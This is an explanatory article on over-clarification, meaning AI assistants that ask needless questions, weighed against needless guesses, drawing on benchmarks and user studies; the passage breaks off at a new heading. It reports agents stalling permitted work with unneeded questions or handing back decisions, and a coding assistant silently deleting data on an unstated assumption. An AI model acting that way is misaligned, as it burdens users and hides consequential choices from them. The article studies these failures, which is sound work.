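# Over-clarification: AI assistants that ask needless questions

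## Needless questions and needless guesses

Over-clarification, or over-asking, is a fault in which AI assistants ask users questions that the work doesn't require. People use these assistants, most of which run on large language models, to answer questions, write code and carry out errands, but they seldom spell out everything a task involves. When something is missing, the assistant can ask or guess, and either can be the wrong choice.

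Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book a table at Marino's for Friday at seven." The assistant needs to ask "For how many people?" because the booking depends on the answer and only the user has it. Asking "Do you mean this coming Friday?" is needless, since hardly anyone would mean another Friday and the user has to reply before anything happens. An assistant that books for two without asking, because most bookings are for two, makes a needless guess. The user could arrive with four guests and find too few seats, which one short question would have prevented.

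Whether a question or a guess is needless depends on the circumstances as much as on the wording. If the assistant can open the user's calendar, and Friday's entry names the guests, then "For how many people?" is needless too. If the user has booked for two at Marino's every Friday since the spring, the assistant can reasonably book for two and mention the assumption.

A *clarifying question* is one the assistant asks the user, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. A *confirmation question* asks the user to approve something the assistant already proposes to do ("There is a table for six at seven; shall I book it?"). An *underspecified request* leaves out information the assistant needs to do what the user wants. *Over-clarification* means asking clarifying questions that the task does not need, and a *needless guess*, or under-asking, means going ahead on an assumption when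 a question is worth asking. An assistant's *asking policy* is the rule by which it decides whether to ask, look something up or act. Developers may write that rule down as an instruction, but the model mostly learns it in training.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks from the data company Scale AI, sorts the gaps in requests by what the assistant lacks: the goal ("Write the summary", without saying of what or for whom), a constraint ("Book a reasonable flight", without a price), an input ("Use the latest dataset", without saying which one) or the context ("Send the report to the team", without saying which team). It separates these from semantic ambiguity, where the words allow several complete answers and the assistant cannot tell which one the user wants. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of how models clarify, includes an example in which a user asks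 where the City-County Building is, and the sensible reply is to ask which city. The difference is slight for the user, who could supply the missing fact in a word or two in both cases.

A request can have a gap or an ambiguity without needing a clarifying question. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does. An assistant should assume the dominant reading and continue. People do much the same with one another. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compared human and model behaviour, found that people do not commonly ask when a phrase is ambiguous, and that the questions they do ask mostly come after they have acted, to check that they got it right. The comparison did not examine how useful a question would have been when people stayed silent, so it does not show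 that their habit served them best.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) catalogues several kinds of needless question, including those that reopen a point the user has already settled and those about details that have no bearing on the task. Guesses differ mainly in whether the user can see them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, distinguishes agents that ask about a vague query, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of having noticed the gap. The user can read a stated assumption and object to it, but an unstated one is harder to catch. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, the assistant takes an instruction to "clean up" some data to mean deleting the entries with missing values. The code runs, and the user may not learn for some time that part of the data is gone.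 *ClarEval* describes this kind of silent guess as the most common failure when the assistant has only one turn to respond.

### Why cutting one error tends to raise the other

Needless questions and needless guesses come from the same asking policy, and the easiest way to change that policy is to make the assistant ask more or less often. Suppose an assistant scores each request by how much a question would help, and asks whenever the score passes a threshold. The scores are imperfect, so some clear requests score high and some underspecified ones score low.

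In an invented example, 20 out of 100 requests need a question. With a strict threshold, the assistant asks on 30 requests, including 15 of those 20, so it makes 15 needless questions and 5 needless guesses. The developer decides that 5 wrong bookings are too many and relaxes the threshold. The assistant now asks on 50 requests, including 19 of the 20 that need a question, so needless guesses fall to 1 but needless questions rise to 31. The *ask rate*, the share of requests on which the assistant asks at least one question, has risen from 30% to 50%. Tightening the threshold again would reverse these changes.

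*CLARA* (2026) compares two ways of deciding when to ask clarifying questions of users who search cancer-genomics data in ordinary language. The CLARA system asked in every case where the answer mattered, but it also asked needlessly on 13 queries. The rival system, which relied on machine learning alone, asked far less often and was more accurate overall, but it failed to ask on one query where the interpretation affected the result. One missed case is little evidence for ranking the two systems, though it illustrates the choice developers face. According to the paper, that choice depends on the use. When people are exploring data, an extra question may be better than an unnoticed change in what the system counts, but in a busy interface people may start to ignore the questions.

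Instructions have a similar effect. When Pu and colleagues told a model that its user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked fewer questions and recovered less of the performance it had lost because of missing information.

To reduce both needless questions and needless guesses, an assistant needs better scores. In the invented example, an assistant that ranked requests better might ask about 22 of them, catching 19 of the 20 that need a question and asking only 3 needless questions. Zhang and Choi's measure lets a system ask about a fixed share of requests, say 10%, and the system picks those where it estimates that an answer would help most. Two systems given the same share ask equally often, so any difference between them comes from how well they choose. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, offers some evidence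 that such differences are large in practice. Methods that asked about vague requests at similar rates differed substantially in how often they correctly judged whether a question was needed, across vague and clear requests combined.

Better ranking still leaves open where to set the threshold for asking. Zhang and Choi don't fix one, because they think high-stakes work justifies frequent questions, urgent work justifies few, and users have their own preferences. The extremes are easier to judge. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, and that an agent that never asks produces confident work that is wrong.

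### How a model learns to ask

After its first training, a language model can continue a request in many ways, including with more requests. Developers turn it into an assistant in further stages, which OpenAI (2022) described when it announced ChatGPT. The first is *fine-tuning*, in which the developer trains the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour it should show. OpenAI had people write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

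The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries responses and training adjusts it towards those that score a higher reward. OpenAI based ChatGPT's reward on human judgement. Trainers ranked several replies to the same message, a second model (the reward model) learned from the rankings to score replies, and ChatGPT's training favoured the replies that scored well. A reward can also come from a formula. For instance, Trinh and colleagues reward a model for asking about real gaps in its instructions and for the number of gaps it closes.

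Both stages affect when the model asks questions, even if no one intended it. If the example conversations contain hardly any clarifying questions, the model has little to learn the habit from. If the people ranking replies prefer full answers over clarifying questions, the reward model will score full answers higher. Rewarding questions has the opposite effect, and may lead the model to ask even when the request is clear.

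Training a model to ask questions, or testing whether it does, requires someone to answer them, perhaps thousands of times. Researchers often use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and answers the assistant's questions. Pu and colleagues remove a piece of information from a complete task and give the simulated user both the original task and the missing piece. They instruct it to answer questions about that piece and to respond to any others by telling the agent to use its best judgement. Trinh and colleagues use a stricter simulated user, which checks each question against a list of known gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". In the booking example, it would answer "For how many people?" with "six" and "Would you like the terrace?" with "irrelevant question".

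This makes tests easy to repeat, and the strict version gives a clear result for every question. But it leaves out most of what makes questions tiresome, because a simulated user replies at once, does not lose patience, and has the right answer, which a real user may never have worked out. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how much each question gains but not the burden it places on the person. Such a test can show that a question obtained something useful, but only studies of people can show whether the answer was worth the bother.

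### Why stopping to ask is different for an agent

In a chat, a clarifying question takes one short exchange with a user who is already at the keyboard. A wrong guess usually takes little more, because the user reads the reply and corrects it. The situation is different for an *agent*, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent's job can be as small as booking a restaurant table, but Pu and colleagues describe workflows of dozens to hundreds of consecutive actions, which the agent carries out while the user does something else.

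Questions are more disruptive when an agent is carrying out a long task. Pu and colleagues list the problems as interruption (the person has to drop other work and recall what the task was), delay (the agent waits, perhaps for hours) and a loss of trust if the questions keep coming. But a wrong guess also does more damage, because later steps build on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

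An agent has to decide when to ask as well as whether to ask. An early question may be needless because the agent would have found the answer itself a few steps later, in a file or a database, while a late one may come after the agent has done things it cannot undo. The agent also cannot ask everything at the outset, because some gaps appear only once the work has begun. For example, one task in Trinh and colleagues' test is to count "quick pit stops" in a database, and the agent learns that "quick" is undefined only after looking through the data.

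Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stops not only to ask clarifying questions but also to offer a choice between approaches, request a missing password or get approval for an action. Users may experience all of these as interruptions, but a change that removes needless clarifying questions may not affect the others.

### From guessing to asking

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it listed as a limitation that the model usually guessed what the user intended when a query was ambiguous, though ideally it would ask. A year later, Zhang and Choi made much the same complaint about the leading assistants in general. The standard tests did nothing to discourage guessing, since they supplied complete instructions and scored only the result. Trinh and colleagues observe that an agent that fills a gap with a lucky guess scores the same as one that asked to be certain. Researchers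 began training models to ask, at first by teaching them to write clarifying questions and later with reinforcement learning on tasks with hidden gaps. Developers did this too. Anthropic says it trains its model, Claude, to ask when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other companies to do the same.

By 2026, results differed between models. Pu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked too much and that Google's Gemini models asked too little. Gulati and colleagues reported a similar split, with GPT-5.2 asking too much and one Gemini model never asking, but every task in their test had something missing, so frequent asking there did not prove that the questions were needless. *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer test that gives agents underspecified tasks, still found few clarification requests when the missing piece was a constraint, such as which data the agent may open or which changes need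 approval. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company intends its model to behave, warns against both errors. It lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make the model annoying, and it also cautions against too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. It tells the model to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity.

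## Telling a needed question from a needless one

To find out whether an assistant over-asks, a person or a language model judge has to label each of its questions as needed or needless. Either one needs a rule for what counts as a question. The judge in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models respond to ambiguous questions, counts any reply that contains a clarifying question, even if the reply also gives an answer. Labellers should also split compound questions. "How many people, and would you like the terrace?" contains a needed question and a needless one, so a single label would be wrong about one of them. Confirmation questions ("Shall I book it?") belong in a separate list because they ask for permission, not information.

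### Six checks

The labeller runs the following checks on each question in order, and stops at the first one that shows the question to be needless.

| Check | Example of a needless question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the user already given the answer? | The user writes "Invoice Hallam for March", and the assistant asks which month to bill. | The request, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions |
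| Could the assistant have looked it up? | The assistant asks which version of Python a project uses, when a file in the project names it. | The tools and files the assistant could open, and a log of what it had opened |
| Would any plausible answer have changed the result? | The assistant asks what to call a temporary file that it will delete a minute later. | The result under each plausible answer |
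| Had the assistant asked before? | The user says the colours don't matter, and the assistant later asks about "the palette". | The assistant's earlier questions and the replies |
| Could the user answer? | The assistant asks someone who has reported a crash about the internal state of the program's cache. | What this user knows or can observe |
| Did the question only hand back a decision? | The user says "Pick any hotel near the venue", and the assistant lists three and asks which to book. | Whether the user had left the choice to the assistant, and whether the user knows something relevant that the assistant does not |

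In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to ask about incomplete software bug reports, and sorted its questions into answerable, unanswerable and redundant. They check for redundancy first. Otherwise redundant questions would be labeled answerable, because users can always answer a question whose answer they have already written down. For example, if a report says that a build fails with exit code 1, the user could answer "What exit code does the build return?", but the answer would add no information.

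Repeated questions can be hard to spot because the wording changes. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, models sometimes asked about finer details of a point the user had already settled. For example, after a user explains that "why" asks about someone's capability, not their motivation, the model may ask several more questions about what sort of capability. The paper counts these as repeats, so the labeller has to compare what two questions are about, not only their wording.

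To check whether an answer matters, the labeller lists the plausible answers and works out what the assistant would have done with each. The question is needless if the results are the same, or if the user would accept any of them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* similarly gives each simulated user a list of the specifications they care about and counts any question outside the list as irrelevant. In its chart-drawing tasks, models offered filters that had nothing to do with the unclear part of the request. Agents can be tested more directly. Pu and colleagues run each incomplete task several times, and if the agents succeed every time, they didn't need to ask for the missing information.

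It is harder to establish whether the user can answer, since the labeller rarely knows the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead count a question as answerable if the answer appears in the complete bug report but not in the shortened one the model saw. They acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the complete report contains. One of their examples is a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, that put unwanted spaces in PDF files. One model asked whether the problem also affected other programming languages and the web version of the document. The judge labelled this unanswerable, although someone who can produce the PDF could probably produce the web version and look. The judge also labelled one model's request for a snippet that reproduces the bug as redundant, but another model's request for a reproducible example as answerable, though both models had seen the same report.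 The paper shortens the questions, so the full wording may explain the difference, but cases like this are a good reason to have a person check a sample of the judge's labels.

Questions that ask the user to make a decision are the most difficult to label, because the answer changes the result. A programmer whose assistant offers a quick fix or a slower, more thorough one may well have a preference. A shop owner asked to pick between two database designs probably doesn't, and will either guess or ask the assistant what it recommends. Such questions could be a large share of those users see. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, a company blog post about Anthropic's study of Claude Code, reports that the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought to clarify a vague request in 13%. These figures don't distinguish between choices that belonged to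 the user and choices the agent should have made itself.

### Why ambiguous wording is a poor test

An assistant can sometimes deal with an ambiguous request by giving both possible answers, so the simpler method of treating every ambiguous request as needing a question would count some needless questions as needed. *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency* (2022) did something close to this with ClariQ, a collection of user requests that people had graded on four levels of clarity. It treated the two clearest levels as needing no question and the other two as needing one. The paper also used a collection of factual questions, measuring their ambiguity by the number of possible answers, but noted that when a question had two answers, they could simply be joined together.

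Similar evidence comes from human conversation. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* used 100 dialogues between pairs of people in a Minecraft-like world of coloured blocks. In each pair, an architect who could see the target structure gave instructions to a builder, who placed the blocks. Experts had marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, and the builders and architects had asked 182 clarification questions. The researchers found only one case where an ambiguous phrase was near the subject of a later clarification question.

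Many of the ambiguous phrases were harmless. When an architect said "that's perfect", the builder could go on to the next step without knowing exactly what "that" was. People asked questions when they were uncertain about the task itself. One builder, who had to place two orange blocks to the right of another block, asked "how should they be oriented". Others asked "diagonally or nah?" about the position of a block and "what color blocks?" when the architect had left out the colour. An instruction to add two blocks has no ambiguous words, but the builder can't follow it without choosing a colour.

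The builders sometimes lost time because they didn't ask about an ambiguous phrase. One took "the previous one" to mean the wrong block and had to correct the work, and another had to rebuild extensively after acting on "the same thing on the other side". A labeller who dismissed every question about ambiguous wording as needless would therefore mislabel some needed ones.

The language models in the comparison asked about ambiguous phrases more often than people did. For the 16 phrases that referred to objects or places in the block world, Llama 3.3 asked 5 questions that addressed the ambiguity and people asked none. This is weak evidence that models judge the need for a question differently, because the researchers had told the model playing the builder to ask a question whenever an instruction was potentially unclear or ambiguous. Also, only one person decided which of the models' questions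 were relevant.

### The over-clarification flags in LHAW

Pu and colleagues automated the labelling in LHAW, their set of tasks with pieces removed. A language model reads each run of a task and sets a list of yes-or-no flags, three of which count as over-clarification.

| Flag | When it applies | When the judge answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant questions | The agent asked more than one question. | The agent repeats a question or asks about information it already has from the user. |
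| Unnecessary questions | Always | The agent asks about information already present in the task prompt. |
| Excessive cost | The agent asked at least three questions. | The agent's "cost-efficiency" is below 0.3. |

The "unnecessary" flag is based only on the text of the task, so it stays off if the answer is in a file the agent could have opened. A separate flag covers information the agent could have discovered by exploring, but it counts as an error of question targeting, not over-clarification. It also applies only where the task is missing a piece that a language model has rated as at least partly guessable. An agent that asks for a detail that was never in the original task but is in the project folder may therefore trigger neither flag.

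The "unnecessary" flag is also inconsistent. Its definition covers information "that was not removed", but its condition for answering yes requires the information to be in the prompt. If the original booking task never mentioned the terrace, "Would you like the terrace?" fits the definition because nobody removed that detail, but fails the condition because the prompt doesn't contain it. The judge has to decide which to follow.

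An agent can ask two useless questions without triggering the "excessive cost" flag, which requires three. The judge's instructions give no formula for cost-efficiency. If it means *gain per question* (the improvement in task success from asking, divided by the number of questions), 0.3 is a harsh threshold, because the highest average in the paper's main results is 0.24. None of the three flags covers questions the user cannot answer or decisions the agent hands back to the user. Because the judge marks whole runs, a run with one needless question gets the same over-clarification mark as a run with six.

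Other tests use narrower definitions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary only if the model asks it after the user has supplied every item the task requires. A question asked earlier doesn't count, even if its answer was obvious.

### Judging by what the assistant knew

A labeller usually has the finished conversation, the user's reply and all the files, which can make a reasonable question look needless. Suppose an agent preparing a client report searches the templates folder, finds nothing and asks the user which template to use. The labeller later finds the template attached to an old email about another subject. The agent could have found it too, but it had no reason to look there, and reading through years of email might have taken longer than waiting for a reply, so the question was needed. It would have been needless if the template had been in the templates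 folder and the agent had asked without opening it.

The labeller should read the log only up to the moment of the question and decide whether an obvious search with the available tools would have produced the answer. The labeller should also consider what the user could be expected to know at that point. "What did the error message say?" is a sensible question even if the user turns out to have closed the window without reading it.

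Hindsight also distorts the check on whether the user's reply would have changed the result. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* gives the example "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", which could refer to the Portuguese player or the Brazilian one. Asking which player may look like a waste of time if the user meant the Portuguese one, because many assistants would have guessed correctly, but it prevents a wrong answer if the user meant the Brazilian. The assistant saw the same words in both cases, so the labeller should consider every plausible reply, not just the one the user gave.

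To measure how much the user's intended reading affects the verdict, the paper ran each ambiguous query once for every possible reading and recorded whether the conversation was clean, meaning it had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. For GPT-5.4 without an instruction to clarify everything, the standard deviation across readings of the same query was between 0.3 and 0.5. A yes-or-no score that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the verdict on one conversation depends heavily on which reading the user intended. The paper partly allows for this by penalizing irrelevant questions less early on, when many readings are still possible. If a request has four readings and two unsettled points, an irrelevant question receives a quarter of the full penalty at the start, half after the assistant has settled one point, and the full penalty once both are settled.

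### When labellers disagree

Labellers can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.875 between two of its authors, who labelled 80 queries as ambiguous or clear and disagreed on only 4. But all 4 were among the 20 clear queries chosen for being hard, which are presumably where an assistant is most likely to over-ask.

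Agreement can be much lower when people judge the questions themselves. For *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), experts in Unix administration read requests for technical help, chose the best of ten possible questions for each, and marked any others they considered valid. Kappa was 0.58 for which questions were valid and 0.15 for which was best. Agreement was 0.87 when one expert's best question only had to be among those the other considered valid. The experts agreed more on which questions were acceptable than on which was most worth asking, so labels of "needed" and "needless" are likely to be more reliable than a ranking.

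Some disagreements end when one labeller points to a fact the other has missed. *Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords* (2021) asked people whether questions about products sought new information. One product description mentioned a "blue grey" chair, and the paper suggests that labellers failed to mark "what is the color of the chair?" as a repeat because the word "color" did not appear in the description. Other disagreements are about what users want, and more careful reading won't settle them.

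*ECLAIR* (2025), a paper on a system that decides when a workplace assistant should ask, added labellers when the first ones disagreed, up to a total of five. This gives every request a label but hides close votes, such as three to two. In *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (2023), labellers identified which messages in a drawing game were clarification requests. When they couldn't decide without more context, they made their best guess and flagged the case. Flags are more useful for measuring over-asking because they show how much of the result depends on uncertain labels.

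### Five questions from one task

In an invented example, a user tells an agent: "Book the team's trains to Leeds for the conference on 14 May. Get the cheapest tickets that have us there by ten. I'll leave the choice of train to you." The agent can open the user's calendar, a shared drive and a booking site.

The assistant first asks, "What time do you need to arrive?" The question is needless because the user has already said by ten, and the labeller can see this from the request alone. Of the five questions, only this one clearly triggers LHAW's "unnecessary" flag.

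The agent then asks, "How many people are going?" The request does not include the number, but the shared drive contains a file called "Leeds conference attendees", and the log shows that the agent had not opened the drive. The labeller marks the question needless because the answer was in an obvious place.

After the user replies that six people are going, the agent searches the drive for "railcard", finds nothing and asks, "Does anyone in the group have a railcard?" A railcard would lower the fare, and the user wants the cheapest tickets. The user says that Amir has one. While checking the files, the labeller finds a scanned expenses form from the previous year that shows Amir's card. The question was still needed, because the form is an image without searchable text and the agent's search could not have found it.

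Next the agent asks, "The 6:40 and the 7:15 cost the same and both arrive before ten. Which would you like?" The answer would change the booking and the user could easily give one, but the labeller marks the question needless because it hands back a decision the user had left to the agent. The agent should have picked a train and told the user which one.

Finally the agent asks, "When do you want to come back?" The calendar shows that the conference ends at five. One labeller thinks the agent could have booked an early evening train. Another points out that the team might stay for dinner, and that the cheapest tickets may be valid on only one train. They can't settle this from the log, so they flag the question as disputed.

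The *needless share*, the share of questions asked that were not needed, is therefore 60% if the question about the return was needed and 80% if it was not.

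## How many questions people put up with, and what answering does to them

A labeller can count the needless questions in a log but can't tell from it how much they burdened the person who answered them. Much of the controlled evidence on that burden comes from search engines and shopping systems, where a question takes a few seconds to answer, and less comes from assistants built on large language models.

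### How long shoppers keep answering

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested how many questions online shoppers would answer. Each participant, a paid worker from Amazon's Mechanical Turk site, read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it, and the participant answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, the screen showed the system's sixteen highest-ranked products. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

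In one version, the system used the correct answer from the product description, whatever the participant said. In the other, it used the participant's answers, including mistakes.

| | Correct answers used (53 people) | People's own answers used (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Average time per answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
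| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |
| Would not want to use it in future | 8.9% | 40% |

The paper concludes that people are willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. These averages don't measure patience well, because most people in the first version stopped when they found the product, which a better system would have found sooner. The second version is more informative, since over half the participants gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. At six seconds an answer, 21 questions take just over two minutes, so time alone probably doesn't explain the tiredness. The participants could also see from the products on the screen when their answers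 weren't helping.

Nearly all the participants in the first version (98%) said the questions were easy, yet about one answer in six contradicted a description they had just read. Most of the errors came from a small group of questions, and the error rate stayed about the same from the first question to the last. An assistant that asks for a fact it could have looked up may therefore get a less accurate answer.

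### Good questions and poor ones

*Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) varied the quality of the questions. Its 89 participants did web searches, such as gathering information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. One group searched without questions. The other saw an optional panel above the results, with a question and up to five answers to click. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A middling one was "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" The poor ones were mostly off topic, like "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"

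People clicked an answer to about 65% of the good and middling questions and 26% of the poor ones. After each search, they rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.33 out of 5 without questions, 3.65 when the panel showed only good questions and 3.00 when it showed only poor ones. Ratings of helpfulness differed more, with 25% positive without questions, 72% with only good ones and 22% with only poor ones.

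The paper concludes from this that poor questions disturb people and that a system should hide them. The ratings fit that conclusion, but satisfaction varied a lot between searches, and the paper marks none of the satisfaction differences as statistically significant (too large to put down to chance). Poor questions added little time, presumably because people could skip the panel and go straight to the results. Searches with only poor questions took 69 seconds on average, compared with 67 without any.

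Searches with a question at every step took over 100 seconds, but that figure is hard to interpret because the paper groups these searches by the kinds of question they contained. Longer searches contain more questions of every kind, so they count towards several groups at once.

The order of the questions may also matter. Average satisfaction was 3.04 when a poor question came before a good one and 3.28 when the good one came first. The paper suggests that a bad first impression could be hard to undo, though this difference is also small. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, similarly found that good questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them.

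Data from ordinary use are more favourable to questions. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in search sessions where people used a clarification panel than in the search engine's sessions overall. However, the engine showed no panel for many queries, and people chose whether to use one, so the difference may come from the kinds of search involved. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that people were less satisfied with panels that offered only two answers than with those that offered more, though no single number above two was consistently best.

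Users could easily skip all of these search panels. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that someone looking at a page of results can go straight to the links, while someone using a spoken assistant may have no such choice. An agent that stops work until it gets a reply is more like the spoken assistant, so the search experiments probably understate the trouble that a poor question from such an agent causes the user.

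### Waiting longer for an answer

People may welcome questions when the subject matters to them and they don't know which details are relevant. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two assistants built by Google, in one-hour sessions with a researcher. One assistant answered immediately, and the other had an instruction to ask four to ten questions first. Participants valued the questions even though they delayed the answer by several turns. But they had volunteered to spend an hour discussing their symptoms, which makes them more patient than most users.

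A larger test compared an assistant that Google had trained to ask about people's circumstances with an ordinary one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants used each assistant for at least three minutes, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the one trained to ask, finding it more helpful, more efficient and better tailored to them, and its questions more relevant. It showed its best answer so far in a column beside the questions and updated it as the person replied. The result therefore supports asking questions alongside an answer, which is less of an imposition than asking them instead of answering.

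### Interruptions in the middle of a task

Most evidence about interruptions to longer work comes from programming, and from assistants that offer suggestions. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a feature that gave unprompted advice on code quality in a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days, and it intervened 229 times. When it offered a review just after developers had committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), they engaged with it 52% of the time. When it stepped in after they had turned down an edit from the assistant, they dismissed it 62% of the time.

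Kuo and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. Developers who tried an early version also asked for advice at the end of a piece of work, and one said he treated writing code and improving it as separate jobs. But what the feature offered may also have mattered. After a commit, it offered to check finished work, whereas after a rejected edit, it offered more ideas from the assistant whose idea the developer had just rejected.

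Developers also interpreted the well-timed suggestions faster (45 seconds on average) than the responses they had requested themselves (101 seconds). These figures do not include the time developers took to get back into their work, which may be longer than the interpretation time when a suggestion interrupts them.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 18 people each did three half-hour programming tasks with different versions of an assistant. It counts an interaction the assistant starts as a disruption only if the person switches attention to it, finds it unhelpful and interruptive, and then dismisses or undoes it. This is a sensible way to find needless interruptions, but it leaves out questions the person needed to answer, which also break concentration. A developer who uses this measure alone will underestimate how much necessary questions disrupt people.

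Neither study covers the delay that worries Pu and colleagues, when an agent stops for hours until its user comes back.

### What two useful questions did to people's checking

Answering an assistant's questions can also change how people treat its recommendations. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used an AI assistant to make three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or finding a flat in Chicago. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant gave its recommendations, and the other half got the recommendations straight away.

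Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference. One part of the smart lock decision was installation. The lock had to be in place within a week, and the person could either install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about preferences in two of the three parts and followed the person's choices. For the third, the researchers' system picked one of the two options at random.

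Each participant received one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock example, the faulty reply suggested fitting the lock, as the person had chosen, but with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. The instructions told participants to check each reply against the requirements but did not mention errors.

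The table gives the main results. Effect size here is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the questions had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat p below .05 as significant.

| | No questions | Two questions | Effect size and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | 0.54, p < .001 |
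| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | 0.42, p = .006 |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.38, p = .024 |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | p = .039 |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | p = .034 |
| Confidence in using the reply (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 | p = .032 |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | p = .020 |
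| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | p = .043 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | p = .009 |
| Faulty replies where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% | p = .14 |

The paper gives no effect sizes for understanding and satisfaction, but its averages and standard deviations imply an effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation on each. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the questions cut reading time by 23% and deciding time by 27%, after allowing for differences between people and between decisions. Both measurements began after the reply arrived, so they leave out the time people spent answering the questions and do not show that asking saved time overall.

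People who answered questions accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct replies than the group without questions, and 13 points more of the faulty ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 points. The questions therefore seem to have made people readier to accept any reply, without making them much worse at telling correct replies from faulty ones. Some of that readiness is an intended effect of asking questions, since the replies fitted these people better. They asked for a change to suit their taste after 11% of replies, compared with 19% in the group without questions.

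The questioned group accepted the additional faulty replies mainly when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about. It accepted 60% of those replies unchanged, but only 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, close to the 39% in the group without questions. It also named the mistake less often in the parts it had discussed (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may leave people feeling that the matter is settled, or that a recommendation based on their own choice may look more carefully considered than it is. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant both asked the question and acted on the answer.

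The evidence that people overlooked more mistakes when they were asked questions is weaker. People who were asked no questions later said they had noticed the specific problem in half of the faulty replies, compared with 40% for people who were asked questions, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .075). Across both groups, people kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the problem.

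The researchers chose the experiment's questions for their usefulness, so it does not show how people react to needless ones. They had GPT-5 write three candidates for each of the 18 parts, rated every candidate, and kept the best. Participants rated the questions they answered at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and few found them much effort. An assistant that asked about something the user had already said might irritate people into checking its reply more carefully, or it might equally give them the same feeling that everything was settled. The experiment cannot show which would happen, or test the claim by Pu and colleagues that too many questions make users trust an agent less.

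The study also covers only two questions per decision, both asked before the assistant replied, and the decisions had no real consequences for participants. It tests only one type of mistake, a broken requirement. In a pilot test with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment.

Even so, these results are a reason not to judge an asking policy by user satisfaction alone. The participants who answered questions were more satisfied but let more mistakes through. A developer who adds questions and sees ratings rise should also check how often users correct the assistant's mistakes.

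### What people say and what they do

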